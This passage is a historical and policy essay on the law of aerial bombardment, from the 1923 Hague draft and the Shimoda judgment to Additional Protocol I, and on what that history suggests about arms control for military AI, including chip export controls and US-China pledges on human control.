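In 1963, a court applied the 1923 rules to the bombing of a city. *The Shimoda Case* records that five people had sued the Japanese government in May 1955 over injuries from the atomic bombs. They sued their own government because Japan had given up its claims against the Allies in the 1951 peace treaty, and they argued that this had taken away their right to compensation from the United States.

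In *Ryuichi Shimoda et al. v. The State* (1963), the District Court of Tokyo accepted that the Hague draft had never become binding law. But it noted that international lawyers regarded the draft as authoritative and that some states had adopted its substance for their forces. It also found the draft's main ideas in the existing rules for land and sea warfare. The court therefore concluded that customary law already prohibited the indiscriminate bombing of an undefended city.

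The court also held that a city was "undefended" unless it was resisting an attempt by land forces to occupy it. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had troops and anti-aircraft guns, but no army was approaching either city. About 330,000 civilians lived in Hiroshima and 270,000 in Nagasaki. Because an atomic bomb would kill soldiers and civilians alike, dropping one was in effect indiscriminate bombing, even if the crew aimed at a barracks. The judges held that both attacks were unlawful and rejected the argument that total war had turned everything into a military objective.

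The judgment would have been less help to the victims of many conventional raids. The court allowed indiscriminate bombing of a city that was resisting occupation, which would have supported Germany's justification for the attack on Warsaw. It also thought that an air force might lawfully bomb a whole area if military targets were packed closely together, the defences were strong and the civilian damage was comparatively small. Bomber Command could have tried to justify bombing parts of the Ruhr on those grounds.

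The plaintiffs lost. The court held that individuals could not claim damages under international law unless a treaty gave them that right, and that American law would not have let them sue either, so the peace treaty had not deprived them of any claim. The judgment came from a district court and bound no other state, but it is still important evidence that judges could find a customary rule despite the silence at Nuremberg.

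### Additional Protocol I beside Article 24

The American bombing of Vietnam and the arrival of many newly independent states gave the ICRC a better chance of getting general rules on bombing into a treaty. A conference at Geneva from 1974 to 1977 finally produced one, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 51 protects civilians from attack, and Article 52 defines a military objective.

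| | Article 24 of the 1923 draft | Additional Protocol I |
|---|---|---|
| Military objective | An object whose destruction brings a distinct military advantage | An object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage |
| List of targets | Closed list | None |
| Civilians near a target | Away from land fighting, no attack if it means indiscriminate bombardment | No attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage |
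| Towns near land fighting | Looser rule | Same rules as elsewhere |
| Several targets in one city | No specific rule | Attackers may not treat clearly separated and distinct targets as one |
| Reprisals against civilians | Not mentioned | Prohibited |

In the imagined city with a shell factory and a railway junction half a mile apart, a commander bound by the Protocol could not bomb the factory, the junction and the streets between them as a single target. He would have to justify each attack separately. He would no longer need to ask whether the factory was "important and well-known", and he could also consider attacking the power station, which was missing from the 1923 list.

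The hardest question remains how many civilians an attacker may expect to kill. The Hungarian delegate objected that weighing civilian lives against military advantage meant comparing "things that were not comparable". Sweden, Norway and Finland wanted to allow such weighing only for civilians in the immediate vicinity of the target. The ICRC's representative replied that the 1923 draft would have required airmen to refrain from any attack that might affect civilians. He warned that a good text was useless if states did not sign, ratify and apply it. The balancing test was adopted, as the great powers wanted.

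Von Bernstorff and Mensching regard this as the downfall of the principle that attackers must distinguish civilians from military targets. They point out that the Protocol bans only attacks whose "primary purpose" is terror, so a commander can welcome terror as a by-product. But like the ICRC's representative, they make the older draft sound stricter than it was, since its limit on harm to civilians near a target depended on the undefined word "indiscriminate". A commander who claims that terror was incidental must still have a military objective and obey the Protocol's other limits. The directive of February 1942, which made built-up areas the aiming points, would plainly fail those requirements.

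### Who is bound today

Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* lists 175 parties as of June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. Russia, China, France and Germany are parties, and the Dutch Treaty Database includes the last three among the many states that attached reservations or declarations. Britain ratified in 1998 but kept a right to respond in kind to serious and deliberate attacks on its civilians, so for Britain the ban on reprisals still depends partly on reciprocity.

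Washington worried that the Protocol might give some non-state fighters the privileges of regular soldiers, according to the ILA American Branch (2016), a body of international lawyers. Bombing was not its main objection. It decided against ratification in 1986. In January 1987 Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, said that the United States nevertheless supported the rules against attacking civilians, terrorising them or causing them disproportionate harm, but not the ban on reprisals. Israel's Supreme Court has treated the core rules on distinction and proportionality as customary law. The positions of India, Pakistan and Iran are harder to establish.

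Governments can accept the same wording and still disagree about what it covers. The United States counts some objects that sustain an enemy's war effort as military objectives, and on that basis it bombed oil tankers that funded the Islamic State and, in 2017, Taliban drug laboratories. Many other governments and lawyers think that raising money for a war is too remote from military action to make an object a military objective. Paul Williams had a similar difficulty classifying jam factories in 1929.

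The nearest modern equivalent of the 1923 draft is HPCR's *Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare* (2009), which experts convened by a Harvard research programme spent six years preparing. Like the 1923 draft, it is not legally binding. It repeats the Protocol's definition of a military objective almost word for word, along with the ban on treating separate targets in a city as one, and presents both as existing law. The ICRC finds that it mainly restates the Protocol, but complains that its rules protecting civilians on the ground were often the minimum everyone could accept. Representatives of the major air forces played a large part in writing it.

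### Law or guided weapons

Lawyers still apply two tests found in the 1923 draft, asking whether a target is a military objective and what advantage its destruction would bring. The ICRC considers large parts of the draft to be customary law. The draft's direct influence on the Protocol is less certain. Hanke observes in *The 1923 Hague Rules of Air Warfare* that one leading commentary on the Protocol gives the draft a brief paragraph and another omits it. Much of the same vocabulary could have come from the naval rules of 1907 and Chamberlain's principles.

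Recent wars offer some evidence that these legal terms have practical effects. Military lawyers reviewed targets during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, and prosecutors at the Yugoslavia tribunal later examined the campaign under the Protocol's definitions, though they opened no investigation. In March 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders, one of them the head of long-range aviation, over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity network. Power stations can be military objectives under the Protocol, so the judges also had to consider whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive. The closed list of 1923 would have simplified the case. But Russia had ratified the Protocol long before it bombed Mariupol in 2022, and does not recognise the court's jurisdiction.

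The rival explanation is that air forces stopped burning cities when they no longer needed to. In May 1972 American aircraft with laser-guided bombs brought down the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam, which had survived hundreds of earlier sorties. Fewer than a tenth of the bombs and missiles that American-led forces used against Iraq in 1991 were guided, but in 2003 about two-thirds were. A commander who can hit a factory with two bombs gains little by burning the district around it, whether or not the law forbids it.

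The dates do not fit this explanation perfectly. Most bombs were still unguided when states adopted the Protocol in 1977, and the United States, which led in guided weapons, did not ratify it. There was also some restraint before the treaty existed and before accurate bombs were widely available. In December 1972 American B-52s dropped more than 15,000 tons of unguided bombs on North Vietnam, mostly around Hanoi and Haiphong. The Vietnamese authorities counted about 1,600 civilian dead in the two cities, whereas about 3,900 tons had killed up to 25,000 people in Dresden. Evacuation and better radar explain part of the difference, but the Americans also chose not to burn the cities, although they hoped the raids would force concessions.

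An attacker's legal obligations also depend partly on the weapons it has. The Harvard manual imposes no general duty to use guided weapons, but it recognises that in some situations an attacker cannot obey the rules without them. A raid may therefore be unlawful for a rich air force with better weapons in store, even if it was the best a poor one could do.

Technology seems to explain the decline of area bombing by wealthy air forces better than law does, because their conduct changed most as their aim improved, whether or not they had ratified the Protocol. But an accurate weapon can still hit the wrong target. In Kabul in August 2021, an American drone hit the car its operators had chosen and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Accuracy also does not limit how many targets an air force attacks. American-led forces used mostly guided bombs against the Islamic State in Raqqa in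 2017, together with heavy artillery, and left much of the city in ruins. In the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, Israel had guided weapons and military lawyers, yet its attacks killed tens of thousands of people and damaged or destroyed most of the territory's buildings. Israel argued that Hamas fought from among civilians, while its critics argued that the harm was excessive or the attacks indiscriminate. Article 51 forbids an air force to treat a city as one target but does not limit how many separate targets it may find there.

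## What the case shows about rules for using AI

Several writers on arms control have used the bombing of cities as a precedent for artificial intelligence. AI is a *general-purpose technology*, meaning one that has many civil and military uses and spreads through the whole economy. The pessimistic argument is that once such a technology has spread, states can no longer keep it from one another and can restrict only its uses. On this view, rules on the use of AI will probably fail because states tried to restrict the use of aircraft for bombing and failed.

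Bombing alone does not support that conclusion. The Geneva Protocol was also a rule on use, and it covered gases that civilian factories made for ordinary purposes, yet it held between the powers that could retaliate. The argument therefore depends on AI being more like the bomber than like gas. It also combines two different failures. Governments never adopted the 1923 code, and in 1940 they abandoned promises they had made the year before. The failure to adopt the code is little evidence of whether armies would obey a rule on AI that their governments had accepted. Finally, a state that cannot take a technology away from its rivals may still be able to limit something they need to use it at full strength, which for AI might be advanced chips.

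### What makes a weapon hard to regulate

The American law professors Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof each compared past attempts to regulate weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) summarises both comparisons and builds on them. Paul Scharre is director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank where Megan Lamberth also worked.

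Watts lists six properties that affect how easily a weapon can be regulated. Effective weapons are hard to regulate, especially if they reach targets that nothing else can. So are weapons that armed forces have already deployed widely and weapons whose wounds military hospitals already know how to treat. Notorious weapons are easier to regulate. Powerful states often try to restrict weapons that might upset the existing order, but Watts thinks they rarely succeed. Attempts to regulate novel weapons have had mixed results.

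Crootof deals only with outright bans and gives eight factors. States are readier to ban a weapon that causes unnecessary suffering or is inherently indiscriminate. They resist a ban if the weapon has proved useful or can do something nothing else can. A narrow, clearly defined ban works better than a broad one, and an earlier treaty on the same weapon can help. Public campaigns have some influence. The last factor is how many states support the ban, and which ones.

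Both think effectiveness probably matters most, much as Royse concluded in 1928. Their lists fit the air war reasonably well. Bombers were effective, widely deployed and able to reach cities that armies could not, while gas was of doubtful use. But Scharre and Lamberth's summary gives no weights for the other factors, and someone who looked mainly at notoriety and public opinion in 1938 would have expected the rules against bombing cities to hold.

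Scharre and Lamberth reduce these factors to two questions. The first is whether states want a restriction, which depends on the weapon's military value weighed against its "perceived horribleness". The second is whether a restriction is feasible, which depends on how clear the line is, whether armed forces can comply, whether rivals can verify compliance, and how many states have to agree.

Lamberth and Scharre think Britain and Germany both wanted to restrain bombing but failed because restraint was not feasible, since the 1923 code was too complicated for wartime and vital targets inevitably stood in or near cities. They see the accidental bombing of London on 24 August 1940 as the crucial event. They write that "accident, miscalculation, and emotion" drove the escalation, and that neither side had decided it would be in its interest. In a shorter article of May 2023, *Arms Control for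 Artificial Intelligence*, they add that states might have controlled bombers better if air defences had turned out stronger.

This account leaves out too much of 1940. The British Cabinet had sent bombers to the Ruhr three months before the bombs fell on London, mainly because of the defeat in France, and the 1942 directive against German morale was deliberate. The disagreement matters for AI because hotlines and incident reports might preserve restraint next time if accidents and misunderstandings ended it in the war, but a hotline would not have helped for long if restraint ended because Britain had no other way to attack Germany. Errors seem to have affected the timing of some steps, but military need made further steps likely.

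### Aircraft and AI compared

| | Aircraft between the wars | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian origin | Civil and military aviation grew up together | Private companies lead, and armed forces adapt their products |
| Cost of conversion | Low for the aircraft, but a bomber force also needed bombs, crews and airfields | Almost nothing for tasks such as hacking, more for weapons that need sensors and vehicles |
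| Speed of spread | Years to build an industry | Months until anyone can download a similar model |
| Visibility of use | High | Often low |
| Attribution | Usually easy for the raid, hard for the crew's intention | Often hard for both |
| Clarity of the forbidden act | Blurred by targets inside towns | Blurred by terms such as "human involvement" |
| Effect of errors | Crews missed, and commanders chose larger targets | A system with bad data may hit the wrong target accurately, many times |

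Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine. They think a "no AI" rule would be less clear than "no gas", because people disagree about which software counts as AI. They also think it would be as impractical as a ban on industrialisation would have been in the nineteenth century. States at the time tried to regulate particular products of industry, such as submarines and exploding bullets, and nobody proposed banning industrialisation itself. Lamberth and Scharre expect any useful rule on AI to be similarly narrow.

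AI spreads much faster than aircraft did, largely because anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of *open-weight models*. Open equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-3 and DALL·E took 14 and 15 months to appear, according to Lamberth and Scharre's 2023 figures.

At that pace, a government that persuaded every developer of closed models to withhold a dangerous ability would gain little more than a year before people could download a model that had it. By contrast, the air clauses of the Treaty of Versailles, despite evasions, kept Germany without a substantial air force for more than a decade.

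Bombing was also hard to hide. Franco's government denied the raid on Guernica but could not conceal the ruins. The use of AI may leave no such evidence. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a "smart" weapon can look just like a "dumb" one because the difference is in the software. An investigator at the site of a strike might learn whose missile hit the building, but not whether a person or a program chose the target.

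Cyberattacks are even harder to attribute. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets, and had broken into about four of them. Anthropic could report this because the attackers were using its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company would have been monitoring their activity.

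Bomber Command used its poor accuracy as an argument for choosing larger targets. AI should weaken that argument by helping weapons hit what their operators choose, but the choice may still be wrong. If a targeting program has an old list of addresses, it may send accurate missiles to dozens of homes before anyone notices the mistake. To the government under attack, this would look more deliberate than the bombs scattered over London by crews who had lost their way. Lamberth and Scharre also worry that governments will be less willing to see AI as dangerous if they believe it has superhuman precision.

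### Copies, inspections and chips

Most of these differences make AI harder to restrict than aircraft. A government that wanted a bomber force in 1935 needed factories, airfields and years of pilot training, and its neighbours could see some of this. Copying a trained model takes little more than storage space. When Meta tried to limit who could use its language model LLaMA, somebody leaked it on the internet forum 4chan.

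Inspectors would have a similar problem, because a government could change its software as soon as they left. Lamberth and Scharre consider fitting military systems with devices that report any change. But a report of an ordinary update on the eve of a war might convince the other side that a treaty had been broken. Another option is to build the permitted program permanently into the hardware.

The interwar attempts also suggest regulating features that outsiders can see. If governments feared swarms of small autonomous drones, they could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they ran. The Allies similarly limited the speed and lifting power of German aircraft in the 1920s, but those limits also held back ordinary airliners. A ban on armed drones would not restrict civilian ones, but soldiers can quickly fit a grenade to a civilian drone, so conversion would again be a problem.

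A third approach is to regulate how AI systems behave, for example how close an unmanned warship may come to another vessel. Lamberth and Scharre compare this to rules against bombing cities, which collapsed in the Second World War. A rule for warships may be easier to keep in peacetime, because two navies that meet can see what each other's ships are doing and neither is fighting for survival.

Chips may make AI easier to control than aviation was. Between the wars, firms in many countries could build aircraft and engines. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, and only a few countries control the equipment needed to make those chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, including chips that foreign factories make with American machinery. Some smuggling would not necessarily defeat these restrictions,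 because a smuggler would have to collect very large numbers of chips.

A limit on chips restricts possession, so it is an exception to the claim that states can now restrict only the uses of AI. It would mainly affect training new models, because running a finished one takes far less computing power. Better methods also reduce the number of chips needed. Between 2012 and 2021, the computing power required to reach a given score on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months. At that rate, a task that needed 1,600 chips would need 100 three years later.

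The United States tightened its controls in November 2026 to cover foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of the second-tier Nvidia chips it could still buy under licence because it was trying to develop its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. The controls may therefore be slowing China down while also giving it a stronger reason to replace American suppliers.

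### What governments have promised so far

The pledges of 1939 were vague and provided no way to establish a breach or deal with a stray raid. Current commitments on military AI vary in how clearly they define what is prohibited, whether a rival could detect a breach, and what would happen after an error.

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The decision this covers is fairly clear, because launching a nuclear weapon is a distinct act that very few people can order, but what counts as "control" is less clear. If a president had five minutes to approve a recommendation that a program had assembled from radar data, he would formally be in control but might depend on the program for everything he knew about the situation.

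The other side would probably not detect a breach. Lamberth and Scharre give nuclear command as an example of a use of AI that an adversary could not observe. The statement also set out no procedure for a false alarm. The commitment may hold anyway, because neither leader has much to gain from letting a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted the same position on its own in 2022. Like the gas ban, the commitment covers an act that senior leaders control and requires them to give up little. Because they give up little, it is weak evidence that either state would accept a rule it found inconvenient.

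After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the US and China announced a channel for incidents involving AI and a regular dialogue about its risks and benefits. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, adds that they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. None of these measures forbids anything. The channel gives the two governments a way to respond to an error, but Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House fact sheet did not define "incident".

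In August 1940, Churchill would have had more reason to believe a German message that the bombs on London were a mistake if the two governments had spent years explaining smaller accidents to each other. The US-China channel could build a record of such explanations in peacetime, if officials use it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

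Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The first version would cover a drone choosing one soldier as its target, while the second would let a general approve an offensive and leave thousands of such choices to machines.

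The account by China's state news agency Xinhua, published in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer still. It says Xi called for AI to remain always under human control, but mentions no rule on military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. In 1939 Hitler could at least be held to a written reply to Roosevelt, whereas the Shenzhen commitment rests on Bessent's description of a conversation. Neither government has announced a way to detect a breach. The incident channel might be used for errors, if both sides count a machine's unauthorised attack as an incident.

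Two days after that meeting, governments in Geneva agreed to develop rules on autonomous weapons within two years. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers. About 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, according to the Reuters report in Chronicle.lu, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, so the decision did not settle whether the rules would be binding. All 128 parties must agree on any text, and Russian objections over procedure had already forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

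Nobody has written the rules yet, so their drafters still have to decide what to prohibit, how to detect violations and how to handle errors. They will also have to decide which weapons the rules cover, because many systems automate part of finding and attacking a target. A rule that a person must approve every attack on human beings would be simpler than Article 24. But an enemy could not easily tell whether a person had approved the attacks, or whether the person approving them was just pressing a button every few seconds.

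The ban on blinding lasers under the same convention is some reason for optimism. It prohibits lasers designed to cause permanent blindness but allows those that measure distances and guide bombs. Lamberth and Scharre count it as a success so far. Because lasers have many civil uses, the ban is evidence that states can prohibit one military application of a widely available technology. However, armies did not yet depend on blinding lasers when they gave them up. Autonomous weapons are more like the bomber, because they are already in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

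Campaigners said the delay in reaching binding rules puts civilians at risk. Lamberth and Scharre doubt that an agreement's legal status much affects whether states obey it, and the ratified submarine rule supports their view. An agreed text would still be useful, because without one each government can promise something slightly different. Some observers want willing states to negotiate outside the convention, where Russia could not block them. Such a treaty could be stricter, but if the main arms producers stayed out, it would resemble the balloon declaration of 1907, which France, Germany and Russia never signed.

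### The case against agreements on AI

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose these efforts altogether. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded four companies, including semiconductor firms. They note that the AI model Claude 4.7 wrote most of the article's middle section, which contains much of the argument about verification.

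They argue that arms control relies on counting weapons and capping their numbers, and that AI gives inspectors nothing suitable to count. The same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, with no change that an inspector could see. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American law would make American companies comply. China is also behind in chips and leading models, so an agreed slowdown would help it catch up.

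Dodge and Hochberg also draw on two historical cases. The Allies knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to enforce it. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful purposes under international supervision, and some of the knowledge and trained people ended up in weapons programmes. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should act without China's cooperation, denying China and its allies chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and expertise while developing its own AI as fast as possible. They cite estimates that the American advantage in these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years.

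Lamberth and Scharre, writing earlier, partly answer this objection. They also consider a total ban unworkable and software hard to inspect, but think states could still restrict a few specific uses. Dodge and Hochberg's objection is strong against a cap on how capable AI may become, because a government that secretly exceeded the cap might gain a great deal. It is weaker against a promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, because a government that broke this promise would take a serious risk with its own forces.

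The history of gas also weakens the claim that agreements cannot restrain a government willing to cheat. Hitler broke many treaties, yet his forces did not use nerve agents against Allied armies. Fear of retaliation explains this better than respect for the Geneva Protocol does. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that a gas attack on London would have been obvious within hours, whereas a program might take over the choice of targets without anyone noticing. This is a good answer, and it suggests that reciprocity will work best for uses of AI whose effects the victim can see and trace to a particular state.

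Versailles is an awkward precedent for Dodge and Hochberg's own proposal. The treaty's air clauses resembled the policy they recommend for China, in which one side denies the other a technology, more closely than an arms control bargain between rivals. German firms responded by building aircraft abroad. Dodge and Hochberg describe similar evasion today. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers said to contain restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services.

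If governments cannot track chips well enough to verify a treaty, they may struggle to enforce an embargo too. But an embargo only has to slow China down, while a treaty has to make each side confident enough to restrain itself. The Versailles air clauses slowed Germany down, and stricter enforcement of a chip embargo might likewise preserve an American lead for some years.

Denial and agreement address different problems, though Dodge and Hochberg present them as alternatives. In November 2026 the United States tightened its chip controls in the same week that Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Bessent said the understanding about human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". Chip controls may delay a rival's next model, but they do not affect how its armed forces use the models they already have.
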